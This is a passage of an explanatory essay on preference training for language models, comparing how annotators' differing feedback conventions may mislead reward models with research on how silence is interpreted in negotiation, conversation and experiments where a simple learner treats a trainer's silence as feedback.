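# Cross-cultural silence as a model for misread annotator feedback in preference training

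## How human feedback becomes a reward signal

Negotiators can misread a pause. Suppose a seller names a price, and the buyer says nothing for ten seconds because she is thinking it over. The seller takes the silence for a refusal and offers a discount.

Developers of AI systems face a related problem when they train on people's judgments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text using very large collections of it. Developers then train them further, partly on judgments of model outputs made by annotators, who may be paid workers or users who press a rating button. Training on these judgments is called preference training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If annotators from different countries or professions use the same buttons in different ways, developers who interpret every press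 the same way will get some of them wrong.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard procedure, which starts with a model already trained to imitate human-written answers. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, and an annotator chooses the better one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The training record includes the prompt, both responses and which one the annotator preferred, but not whether the annotator chose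 it for the name or for the careful tone.

Many such choices go into fitting a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers often build it from an existing language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

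P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or roughly 0.73, and annotators should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting starts from the choices and finds the scores that make them most probable. If 73 of 100 choices went to A, those scores are about 1 apart. Adding 10 to both scores would fit the choices equally well, because the formula depends only on the difference.

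In the last step, developers train the language model itself, called the policy because it is treated as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. No person judges these new responses individually. Liu and colleagues explain that mistakes in the scores can grow at this point because optimisation concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the original data. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the choices, but they still rely on the Bradley–Terry formula and its assumptions.

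The formula has no term for who is choosing, so it assumes that every annotator has the same reward function and sees the same worth in a given response. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) drops this assumption and gives each type of person a separate reward function. The formula also assumes that all annotators express worth in the same way, so that a given difference in worth between two responses always produces the same odds of a given choice. The 2026 paper keeps this second assumption, since people of every type still choose by the Bradley–Terry rule. The second assumption is a feedback model, meaning that it specifies how likely the learner takes each feedback act to be, given how good the response is.

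### What annotators can do, and what they can leave undone

A feedback act is anything an annotator does or omits that the learner can record. Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common interfaces. In some, annotators choose between two responses. In others, they rate how strongly they prefer one, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Annotators may also score a single response from 1 to 5, and many chat applications show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Written critiques and example answers are feedback too, but most of the methods that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys take only pairwise preferences as input.

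| Feedback act | What the learner can record | Room for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | A or B | None: an annotator with no preference must still pick |
| Graded score | A number for one response, or a degree of preference between two | Some, if the scale has a midpoint |
| Tie | No difference between A and B | Some: the button can also cover doubt, or reluctance to criticise |
| Skip | An item without a judgment | Yes: the reason stays unknown |
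| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | One positive or negative mark | Yes: a user can ignore both buttons |
| No response | At most, the fact that a user received the reply | Complete |
| Response time | The delay before a choice | Yes: the delay is itself a pause |

Developers discard some of this detail before training. According to Lambert, even answers on the eight-point scale end up as a binary signal, chosen or rejected. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) also describes this as common practice. Converting answers to a binary signal removes some differences between annotators, because someone who readily clicks "much better" and someone who never goes beyond "slightly better" leave identical labels. It does not remove differences in whether annotators choose at all. In the account of RLHF in *RENEW* (2026), a tie gets the label 0.5, halfway between the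 two possible choices, which pulls the two scores together during fitting. A tie that an annotator pressed out of courtesy has the same effect as one that followed a careful comparison.

The Bradley–Terry formula requires a winner and a loser or, at most, a tie, so it can't use skips, unrated replies or delays. A developer who wants to use these has to add an assumption about what they mean. Discarding them also involves assuming that the people who kept quiet would have judged much as the others did.

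### Human judgments beside AI labels and automatic checks

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. In many pipelines, another language model compares the responses. In *Lecture 7* of a course on the subject, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent, and says AI feedback has become the default. For mathematics and code, developers can often check an answer against a known solution instead of relying on opinions. Otherwise, they may write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies one at a time. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), from November, calls training on automatically checked or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage.

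For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes giving up the conventional reward model with its single score. Instead, the model being trained also acts as the judge, using rubrics and only a minimal set of human annotations.

Other developers have kept more human feedback. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, write in *Who's in Charge?* that "human feedback continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. Liu and colleagues regard automatic checks as a complement to human feedback, since a checker can confirm a sum but does not directly measure helpfulness or tone. Lambert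 calls the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown, and adds in the lecture that leading laboratories treat their human data as a competitive advantage. So even if an error in human labels were measured well, the resulting error in a commercial chatbot would still be unknown.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which is a language model that writes an evaluation before giving a score. NVIDIA trained it to reproduce preference rankings and helpfulness scores, treating the recorded values as the ground truth. The training data combined HelpSteer3, a set of human annotations in several languages; votes from Arena, a public site where users compare models; and synthetic safety examples. Any consistent difference in how annotators use the scale would become part of the training target, and it could affect more than one model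 because *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reused the same data. Using an AI judge trained on human scores does not avoid this problem if the scores already contain it.

### Values, conventions and random error

Suppose two annotators, Ines and Paul, read the same chatbot answer. Ines gives it 5 out of 5 and Paul gives it 3, though both find it adequate. Ines gives a 5 when nothing needs fixing. Paul saves 5 for answers that surprise him and gives adequate ones a 3.

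Ines and Paul follow different feedback conventions. A feedback convention is a group's regular way of matching feedback acts to what its members think of a response. This is looser than the philosopher David Lewis's definition, in which people keep to a convention partly because they expect others to. The group that matters for training is the annotator pool, meaning annotators recruited from one place, language, profession or platform. The gap between Ines and Paul will recur on item after item if they are typical of two pools, but it may average out across a large and mixed workforce if it only reflects their personal habits.

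The same 5 and 3 could have other causes. Perhaps Ines wanted a short answer and got one, while Paul wanted sources and found none. In that case they value different things, and each score accurately reflects the annotator's opinion. Or the difference could be random error, if both would normally have given a 4 but Ines had just read several terrible answers and Paul was tired.

Two annotators' scores can differ because of values, conventions or random error. Let r be the worth an annotator sees in a response, and f the way the annotator turns that worth into a feedback act. Annotators with different values differ in r, while those with different conventions differ in f. If the scores differ only through random error, both annotators have the same r and f.

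Each case calls for a different response from the developer. Random error shrinks as data accumulate, because the tired days and the generous days roughly cancel over several hundred answers. Paul's average would still sit below Ines's. A learner that took this gap for a difference in quality would make a systematic error, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. If Ines and Paul want different things, someone has to decide whose wishes count, which is the first difficulty *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) raises in its criticism of RLHF. If they differ only in convention, the developer can translate between the two conventions, and neither Ines nor Paul has to give anything up. Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more biased. That is reasonable for slips and bad days, but a convention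 shared by a whole pool of annotators would bias the human data.

Statistical work on RLHF has concentrated on values and error. Liu and colleagues say annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common remedy multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability factor, β, for each annotator. With a reward difference of 1, an annotator with β = 3 picks the better response about 95% of the time, and one with β = 0.2 only about 55%. This suits careless annotators, but Paul is not careless, and his scores may follow his opinions perfectly. An annotator who marks small differences as ties out of politeness would get a low β, as if they were a poor judge.

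Pairwise choice deals with part of the problem. Ines and Paul would both choose the adequate answer over a bad one, because each compares the two on a single personal scale and the offset cancels. The offset does not cancel when the developer compares Ines's score for one answer with Paul's score for another equally good one. Asking Paul to rate the same answer again a week later would help expose random error, but it is much harder to separate a strict scale from strict standards. If Paul scores everything low, he may use the numbers differently or he may be harder to please, and the scores alone cannot show which. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators' preferences differ, pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how those preferences are distributed; that takes rankings of three or more responses. The proof covers only differences in values, and unknown differences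 in annotators' conventions would add to the uncertainty.

Developers can also act before they collect any data. Paid annotators generally receive detailed instructions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* notes that developers sometimes calibrate the labels for each annotator, though they do not always document how. A guideline that defines 3 as "adequate" might be enough to align Ines's and Paul's ratings. A user who sees two thumbs under a reply usually has no such guideline, so conventions can influence ratings from everyday use more than those from paid annotators.

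In the comparison with negotiation, the pause corresponds most directly to a delay, a skip or an unrated reply, and more loosely to a tie or to Paul's 3. The negotiating culture corresponds to the annotator pool, and the listener to the reward model, which applies one feedback model to every annotator much as the seller applied one meaning of silence to the buyer. Evidence about negotiators' silence supports only the claim that groups differ in their conventions. For the comparison to matter in training, annotator pools must differ in a similar way, the reward model must not account for the difference, and the resulting error must be large enough to change what the policy learns. No study seems to have isolated a feedback convention and traced it into a reward model, so each of these conditions needs its own evidence.

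## What studies of silence across cultures found

The comparison between annotators and negotiators rests on the claim that a pause means consideration in one culture and rejection in another. The usual evidence for this claim is a story about Americans bargaining in Tokyo. Researchers have also filmed negotiations, timed the gaps in ordinary conversation and played edited recordings to listeners in several countries, and their results only partly agree with the story.

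### The price cut in Tokyo

Small Business Trends (2011), a website for small-business owners, published a version of the story in which an American team offers to do a job for $100,000. The Japanese team says nothing for two minutes, so the Americans lower their price to $90,000. The Japanese had been going to accept the first offer. The writer got the idea from an acquaintance, who explained that a long pause in Japan was traditionally a sign of respect, showing that a proposal deserved thought.

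The scene begins with the word "Imagine". A more recent retelling, *Key Insights for Successful Negotiations with Ulrike Schaede*, from the Japanese business-training company GLOBIS, begins "Picture this scenario" and has a Western technology company making concession after concession in a dimly lit boardroom. Neither version names a firm or gives a date. The story also depends on knowing that the silent side was about to accept. In a real negotiation, someone would have had to ask them afterwards and get a frank answer.

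The advice behind the story is at least twenty years older than the 2011 version. In the Los Angeles Times (1991), John Graham, a marketing professor who advised Ford and AT&T, warned American executives that they make concessions fastest when the other side keeps them waiting. He called their inability to tolerate silence their biggest problem in Asia. Graham had spent years filming negotiators, so his account is better evidence than an imagined boardroom scene, but it summarizes his experience without describing a case that anyone can check.

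A silence that Graham did have on tape ended without a concession. At Toyota's American headquarters in California, a US executive proposed opening new production facilities in Brazil and waited for a reply. Three Japanese executives sat with lowered eyes and folded hands for 25 seconds. The American finally said, "I don't think this is getting us anywhere!", and the meeting ended in stalemate. *How not to lose the trade wars by cultural gaffes*, a magazine profile of Graham from the late 1980s, remarks that the American was right. It lists dead silence among the ways Japanese negotiators avoid a direct "no", along with asking a counter-question, changing the subject and leaving the room. On that account, the American took the silence for a refusal because it was close to one, and the error was the outburst. The profile recommends waiting and then quietly asking another question.

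Advice books also disagree about what silence means. Akutsu (阿久津), in *日本人のネゴシエーションスタイルについて* ("On the Negotiating Style of the Japanese"), reviewed foreign writers' advice since 1970. Rosalie Tung's 1984 book attributed long silences to a wish to avoid confrontation. Three years later, Edward and Mildred Hall told Americans to prepare for silence because the Japanese like to sit quietly and think. With the respect in the 2011 story and the "strategic silence" that GLOBIS describes, the same behaviour has four explanations. An American who drops the price has misunderstood if the silent buyer is thinking or showing respect, but has understood if the buyer is politely refusing. If the silence is a tactic, the American has felt the pressure that the buyer meant to apply.

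Tung also surveyed 582 American companies and got 114 usable replies, which Akutsu summarises. About 93% of respondents had noticed differences in negotiating style, and 67% mentioned that the Japanese side avoided direct confrontation. Great patience with silence is listed among the other differences, without a percentage. These are only the American side's impressions, and they are old. Baber, in *Looking inside Japanese-Japanese Intracultural Business Negotiation*, observes that much of what people now use as knowledge about Japanese negotiators seems to date from the bubble economy of roughly 1986 to 1991 and the years just after it. The anecdotes and the survey are decent evidence that Americans of that period found Japanese silences long and uncomfortable, but they don't establish what the silences meant.

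### Silence on tape

Recordings matter here because negotiators' impressions can be wrong. Americans often complained to Graham that Japanese negotiators hid their feelings behind poker faces. But when Graham counted facial expressions, the Japanese frowned more often than the Americans (5.3 times per ten minutes of bargaining, compared with 3.8) and smiled slightly more. The Americans had overlooked expressions they did not expect at that moment. An impression that the Japanese are always silent could be unreliable for similar reasons.

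Graham (1985), in *The Influence of Culture on the Process of Business Negotiations*, filmed three pairs of negotiators from each of three countries, Japan, the United States and Brazil, as they played buyer and seller in a simulation. Graham recorded their verbal and nonverbal behavior and presented the differences as hypotheses for later research. This caution was appropriate because, with only three pairs per country, one unusually quiet pair could skew a national average. The profile reports counts from the tape collection, which had by then grown to 150 cassettes. Brazilians said "no" more than 40 times in half an hour, Americans 4.7 times and Japanese 1.9 times. A gap that large is hard to attribute to one unusual pair, though it measures the use of a word rather than silence.

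Each pair in the 1985 study came from a single country, so the tapes could show what is normal among Japanese negotiators but not how an American interprets their behaviour. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Brazilian, Japanese, and American Business Negotiations*, Graham (1983) found that results between Japanese businessmen depended mainly on who was buying and who was selling, while results between Americans depended mainly on how far the negotiators tried to solve problems together. Buyers have higher status than sellers in Japan, so silence there may mean different things depending on which of them is silent.

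Researchers later used the simulation to build a large database. Graham, Mahdavi and Fatehi-Rad (2020), in *Finding Potential Speed Bumps and Pitfalls in Buyer–Seller Negotiations in Twenty Cultures*, describe 1,198 businesspeople from twenty cultural groups, all with at least two years of full-time work experience. They bargained over the prices of three products for up to an hour and took 35 minutes on average. Afterwards, each person recorded the deal and filled in a questionnaire about their approach, their satisfaction and their feelings about their partner. Negotiating habits and their results varied widely between groups. People were happier with a deal when they liked their partner, and this was the only one of the six relationships the researchers tested that held in all twenty groups.

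This supports the general claim that cultures negotiate differently far better than three pairs do. It bears less directly on silence, because the questionnaire had no question about what a pause had meant. Graham and colleagues also caution that researchers in this field seldom repeat one another's studies, that data collection took 36 years, and that no group behaves uniformly.

*How Silence Can Help Win-Win Negotiators*, an article in the business school publication INSEAD Knowledge, reports that in bank meetings, Japanese managers were silent for an average of 5.15 seconds per minute and American managers for 0.74 seconds. When they changed topic, the Japanese paused for 6.5 seconds and the Americans for 1.7. The article does not name the study or say how many meetings it covered. The figures may come from *Yappari, As I Thought*, a paper on how people listen and talk in Japan, but this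 is unconfirmed.

If the numbers are right, silence took up nearly 9% of the Japanese meetings and a little over 1% of the American ones. But a total per minute doesn't show where the silences fell. A group that pauses for 6.5 seconds at each change of topic would reach 5.15 seconds a minute by changing topic about every 76 seconds, even if nobody ever paused before answering a colleague. To know whether Japanese managers wait longer after a proposal, which is what the Tokyo story is about, a researcher would have to measure those pauses separately.

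Experts' estimates have the same weakness. Michael Handford, a professor of linguistics, put the silence that people can tolerate at one or two seconds for Spanish speakers, three or four for English speakers and five or six for Japanese speakers, according to The Japan Times' *Professor finds meaning in silence* (2010). Handford also observed that Japanese students often miss their chance to join a discussion because they are used to waiting longer. Foreign classmates then conclude that the Japanese students don't talk much. The classmates misjudge how long a silence has to last before it means anything, which is a different error from mistaking a yes for a no.

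### How fast people answer a question

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Tanya Stivers and colleagues tested reports that speakers of some languages, such as Japanese, generally leave longer gaps in conversation. They filmed informal conversations in ten languages, in places as different as the United States, Laos, Namibia and Papua New Guinea, and measured the time between the end of a yes-or-no question and the start of the reply.

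Across all ten languages, the gap between a question and its answer averaged 208 milliseconds, and each language's average was within roughly 250 milliseconds of that. Danish speakers were the slowest, at 469 milliseconds. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, which reviews the results, reports that Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, so they typically began to answer almost as soon as the question ended.

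This result is compatible with the silences in the bank meetings because the two measurements are of different things. Someone who answers "did you eat?" without delay can still sit quietly for six seconds before raising a new subject at work. The result does rule out a general Japanese slowness to respond.

Stivers and colleagues found that the same factors affected response speed across the languages. People confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the ten languages. They also nodded or shook their heads faster than they spoke, and answered faster when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers told the journalist Ed Yong, in *How Turn-Taking and Short Gaps in Conversation Are Universal* (2016), that immediately refusing a friend's invitation to a film feels unkind, so "it's better to have a gap before you turn someone down".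 A friend who notices the gap can then soften the invitation before hearing the refusal. Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk, call welcome replies "preferred" and unwelcome ones "dispreferred", and delay is a common sign of a dispreferred reply.

Yong mentions reports of minute-long pauses in Scandinavian conversation, but the study found nothing of the sort. The researchers suggest that such reports arise because people are so sensitive to conversational tempo that a difference of a quarter of a second can feel like a different way of being. On this view, a traveller who finds the locals cold or pushy is responding to a real but very small difference in timing.

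Other languages may fall outside the range found in these ten. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds between question and answer across 62 cases. About half of all silences in the recordings lasted more than 900 milliseconds. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly with those for the ten languages because the methods differed. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. Groups seem to differ in tempo by measurable amounts, usually well under a second.

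### What listeners infer from a delay

In *Judgments concerning the valence of inter-turn silence across speakers of American English*, Roberts, Margutti and Takano (2011) tested how listeners interpret silence before a reply. They made recordings in English, Italian and Japanese, modelled on a real telephone call between friends. In each, one friend either made a request or gave an opinion that invited agreement (an "assessment" in conversation analysis). The researchers edited the gap before the reply to last 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. Native speakers in their home countries then rated on a numbered scale how willing the second friend seemed to comply with the request, or how much the friend seemed to agree with the opinion.

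The study tested three lengths of silence in two kinds of exchange, with American, Italian and Japanese listeners. In all three groups, ratings fell significantly as the gap grew, with listeners hearing a delayed reply as a less willing one. Average ratings also differed between the groups, which Roberts and colleagues interpret as a difference in how much agreement people expect. Japanese listeners were the most tolerant of long gaps and Italians the least.

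Of the research on silence, this experiment is the closest to the question about annotators, because it presents one signal to several groups and records what each infers. The fall in ratings is the more secure of its two results, because it occurs within each group, among people who heard the same language and used the same scale. The difference in averages compares Japanese people who heard a Japanese recording with Americans who heard an English one. Roberts and colleagues report in their notes that the same stretch of talk lasted 4.8 seconds in English, 6.2 in Italian and 7.35 in Japanese. A gap of 1.2 seconds was a quarter as long as the English talk but about a sixth as long as the Japanese, so it may have stood out less to the Japanese listeners.

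The averages are also hard to compare because the listeners gave numbers on a scale, and groups may use scales differently, as Ines and Paul did. A lower average could mean that a group expected less agreement or that its members avoid the top of any scale.

Garcia Hernandez (2024) used the same three silences in a bachelor's thesis, with speakers of Dutch and of Papiamento, a creole language of the Dutch Caribbean. Longer silences again made the person seem less willing to help. The effect looked larger among Papiamento speakers, but the interaction between silence and language group was not significant, so the study did not establish a difference between the groups.

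Theresa Matzinger and colleagues tested whether listeners judge a pause differently when the speaker is foreign. In their first experiment, 100 Polish listeners heard short Polish conversations in which the reply came after 0.2 or 1.2 seconds, from either a native speaker or a Chinese learner of Polish with a clear accent. When somebody asked a favour, the reply was always yes. Listeners judged native speakers less willing when they took 1.2 seconds to agree, but the delay made no difference to how willing accented speakers seemed. When the reply answered a trivia question, listeners took a long pause as a sign of less knowledge and confidence whoever was speaking, though the accent lowered those ratings about five times as much as the pause did.

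The team then reversed the experiment, using 100 Chinese listeners, Chinese conversations and Polish learners of Chinese. The results were almost identical, according to the University of Vienna's press release *The Sound of Silence* (2025). *A Cross-Cultural Approach to Cognitive State Attribution* concludes in its abstract that cultural factors had minimal influence on the judgments.

Results from two countries and two pause lengths cannot rule out cultural differences elsewhere. The effect of accent is more interesting for preference training. A learner's accent gave listeners a reason to think the speaker needed time to find the words, and they allowed for this when judging willingness, though they still counted the pause against the learner's knowledge. In effect, when judging willingness, they interpreted a pause differently depending on who was speaking. A reward model that receives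 no information about the annotator has no equivalent cue.

### Reversed meaning or shifted baseline

Given these results, it is important to separate two possibilities that are hard to tell apart in the Tokyo story. Two cultures might attach opposite meanings to a long pause, or both might treat a longer pause as a worse sign but differ in how long a pause they consider normal.

A little algebra makes the difference plain. Let u be a speaker's reluctance, from 0 for someone quite willing to 1 for someone set against the proposal, and let the speaker's pause be

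t = b + k × u

Here b is the pause that the speaker leaves when willing, which is the baseline, and k is the extra time that full reluctance adds. A listener who hears the pause works backwards from the habits of the listener's own group, b′ and k′:

estimated reluctance = (t − b′) / k′

In this example with invented numbers, the listener comes from a group where willing people pause for 1 second and unwilling people for 9, so b′ is 1 and k′ is 8. The listener meets speakers with four different habits.

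| Speaker's habit | Pause when willing | Pause when unwilling | Listener's estimates of reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the listener's | 1 s | 9 s | 0 and 1, both correct |
| Shifted baseline | 5 s | 13 s | 0.5 and 1.5, both too high by 0.5 |
| Reversed meaning | 9 s | 1 s | 1 and 0, the wrong way round |
| Pause unrelated to reluctance | 5 s | 5 s | 0.5 and 0.5, whatever the speaker thinks |

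If the baseline is shifted, the listener overestimates the reluctance of everyone in the other group but still ranks them correctly. Learning the group's usual pause and subtracting it corrects the error. If the meaning is reversed, the listener ranks the speakers in the wrong order, and subtracting the average pause doesn't change that order. The listener could discover the problem only from other evidence of what the speakers wanted, such as whether they signed. If pauses are unrelated to reluctance, the listener should ignore them.

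The American who cuts the price in Tokyo could be making any of these mistakes. If Japanese buyers pause longest over the offers they respect most, the meaning is reversed. If they pause for a long time over every offer and a little longer over bad ones, the baseline has shifted. If they pause equally long over all offers, the pause is unrelated to the answer. The seller would cut the price in all three cases, so the anecdote wouldn't show which mistake it was, even if somebody had documented it. To find out, a researcher needs to compare how long the same people pause before accepting and before refusing.

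Comparisons of short gaps in conversation suggest that delay signals reluctance across cultures. Stivers and colleagues found that refusals and denials tend to come later than confirmations across very different languages. Roberts and colleagues found that listeners in three countries judge a delayed answer as less willing. *Intercultural Communication Issues between Japanese & Americans*, a discursive essay without measurements, says that both peoples use the cold shoulder and the silent treatment to show displeasure, but that the Japanese are much more comfortable with a pause in normal conversation. Matzinger's listeners treated an accented speaker's delay before granting a favour as unrelated to willingness. None of these experiments found a true reversal, in which delay would count as a good sign, and the evidence for one is people's own explanation that they pause out of respect.

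This changes what we can conclude from the comparison with annotators. If Paul gives an adequate answer a 3 and Ines gives it a 5, their baselines differ, and a developer who knows Paul's usual scores can correct for that. A reversal would require something more unusual, such as one annotator pool skipping answers it thinks can't be improved and another skipping answers it thinks are too poor to bother with. That is possible, but research on silence gives more reason to expect shifted baselines.

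### Fractions of a second and half a minute

It would be a mistake, though, to treat the experiments as a refutation of the Tokyo story. They concern much shorter silences.

| Silence | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap before answering a yes-or-no question, ten languages | 0.007 to 0.47 s | Stivers and colleagues |
| Edited gap before a reply to a friend | 0, 0.6 or 1.2 s | Roberts and colleagues |
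| Change of topic in a bank meeting | 1.7 s (American), 6.5 s (Japanese) | INSEAD Knowledge |
| Pause in a simulated job negotiation | 3 s or more | Curhan and colleagues |
| Silence after a proposal at Toyota | 25 s | *How not to lose the trade wars by cultural gaffes* |
| Silence in the imagined Tokyo meeting | 120 s | Small Business Trends |

The imagined silence is a hundred times as long as the longest gap that Roberts and colleagues tested. Length matters because it changes what a speaker can be doing. Yong notes that it takes at least 600 milliseconds to retrieve a single word and get ready to say it, and about 1,500 for a short clause, so people who reply within a fifth of a second must have begun to prepare while the other person was still talking. A one-second delay in a chat between friends suggests that something has disrupted this preparation, and a coming refusal is a common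 cause. In 25 seconds, a negotiator can work out a margin, wait for a senior colleague to speak first or let the other side grow uncomfortable. The meaning of a silence that long can depend more on convention, so a reversal might appear there even though none appears at one second.

Walsh's *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* describes the best experiments on longer pauses, by Jared Curhan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four colleagues. In the first of four studies, pairs of participants played a recruiter and a job candidate and bargained over several parts of a pay package. A computer program marked every silence of three seconds or more. Breakthroughs in the negotiation were more likely just after these silences than at any other point. People might simply fall quiet when they are about to have a good idea, so in three further experiments the researchers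 privately told at least one negotiator to pause. Those who paused became more reflective and more likely to spot terms that gave both sides more of what they wanted.

Curhan had expected the other side to resent the silence but found no sign of it. The benefits disappeared only when the researchers stressed the difference in status and the lower-status candidate paused. That candidate also felt worse about the process. The productive pauses lasted about three to nine seconds, according to Quartz's *Is silence a good negotiation tactic*.

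These studies varied silence and status, not culture, so they don't show whether Japanese and American negotiators would differ. They are evidence against part of the popular account, the claim that a pause of several seconds is bound to feel like rejection to anyone not raised to value silence. But the evidence on that claim is mixed. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a Dutch study in which four seconds of silence were enough to make participants feel rejected. A lull is perhaps more alarming to people who expect easy conversation than to people working out salary figures. Curhan also pointed out that the experiments didn't examine what people say before they go quiet. Asking for a moment to think, for example, gives the other side a reason for the silence.

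None of these studies tested all of the original claim. To do that, researchers would need to record real bargaining pauses of ten seconds or more, ask the silent side immediately and privately what they were thinking, and have listeners from both cultures judge the same recordings. The second step is missing from the anecdotes. Developers could take that step with paid annotators by asking some of them, soon after a skip or a tie, what they meant by it.

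## Experiments in which a trainer's silence was the feedback

In the 2010s, researchers who built trainable computer characters had people teach a simple program with rewards and punishments. They recorded each time the person did nothing, and in some studies asked afterwards how the person had decided, whereas nobody in the Tokyo stories asks the silent buyers what they were thinking. The researchers also measured what happened when the program interpreted the silence correctly, ignored it or read it as the opposite of what the trainer meant. These experiments are the closest match to the negotiation case, because the silence is itself feedback and the learner has to interpret it.

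These experiments are also old, and their learners were very simple: a cartoon dog with four possible moves, a Pac-Man, and a simulated robot sorting screws. None was a language model, and none of the studies compared trainers (the counterparts of annotators) from different countries.

### A model of when trainers say nothing

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, started from dog training. Many dog trainers give a treat when the dog does the right thing and do nothing otherwise, so silence suggests the dog made a mistake, whereas silence from a trainer who only scolds mistakes suggests the dog did well.

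Their model describes a trainer with three numbers. The trainer first judges whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. After judging an action correct, the trainer stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise gives a reward. After judging it incorrect, the trainer stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise gives a punishment. Silence can therefore arise in two ways after any action, depending on whether the trainer judged it properly:

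P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ−

P(silence after an incorrect action) = ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ−

A trainer who misjudges 5% of actions, rewards most good ones and lets most bad ones pass might have ε = 0.05, μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. The probability of silence is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14 after a correct action and 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.86 after an incorrect one. After one silence, a learner that uses these values and starts with even odds will estimate a 14% chance that its action was correct. If it instead uses the opposite values, μ+ = 0.9 and μ− = 0.1, it will estimate an 86% chance, reaching the wrong conclusion with equal confidence. If it sets both to 0.1, the probability of silence is the same in either case, so silence doesn't change its estimate.

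Rewards and punishments don't cause this trouble. With ε at 0.05, a reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one, whatever the values of μ+ and μ−, so learners with opposite assumptions about those values still interpret every reward the same way. But explicit feedback won't correct the mistaken learner, because the silences outweigh it. If the learner repeats a wrong action 1,000 times, the trainer will stay silent about 860 times, punish it about 95 times and reward it by mistake about 45 times. The learner counts each silence as evidence of roughly 6 to 1 in the action's favour, and 95 punishments can't outweigh 860 silences. The error is systematic because more feedback makes the learner surer of the wrong action.

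In the terms used for pauses, silence from a trainer who only rewards and silence from a trainer who only punishes have reversed meanings. When a trainer responds to nearly everything, silence is almost unrelated to the quality of the action.

### How dog trainers and crowdworkers behaved

Loftin and colleagues studied people's feedback habits by asking them to teach a cartoon dog to run at rats. The dog started in the middle of a screen and could run up, down, left or right, and the rats came towards it from twelve points around the edge. Participants could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified each session by whether the participant gave explicit feedback after more than half of the correct moves, and whether they did so after more than half of the incorrect ones.

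| Strategy | After correct moves | After incorrect moves | Volunteer sessions | Crowdworker sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually a reward | Usually silence | 125 | 59 |
| Balanced | Usually a reward | Usually a punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Punishment-focused | Usually silence | Usually a punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Usually silence | Usually silence | 3 | 10 |

The crowdworker column combines versions of the task in which the character looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. The character's appearance did not significantly affect the strategies people used. The volunteer column counts sessions, so someone who trained three dogs counts three times. An earlier conference paper, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues' *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), labels the same figures as participants, which can't be right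 because only 169 people took part.

The volunteers came from a university game design class, a computer science mailing list, a Facebook group about positive-reinforcement training and a Japanese dog forum. In the first of two volunteer studies, people with more experience of training dogs were significantly more likely to reward good moves and ignore bad ones. Loftin and colleagues report results by experience but not by nationality, so we can't tell whether Japanese trainers used silence differently from American ones.

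Volunteers were reward-focused in 55% of sessions, compared with 14% for crowdworkers training the same cartoon dog. This is good evidence that groups of people can use silence differently on the same task. The obvious explanation is a convention that dog trainers learn from each other, but the comparison isn't clean. The crowdworkers earned a bonus if the dog reached 90% accuracy, which gave them a reason to respond to everything, and the researchers excluded crowdworker sessions in which the dog learned less than half the task.

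The fully reversed convention, in which silence means approval, appeared in only 10 of the 746 sessions in the table. Research on conversation also gave little support for reversals. The common difference was between trainers whose silence was a bad sign and trainers who were seldom silent and whose silence carried little information.

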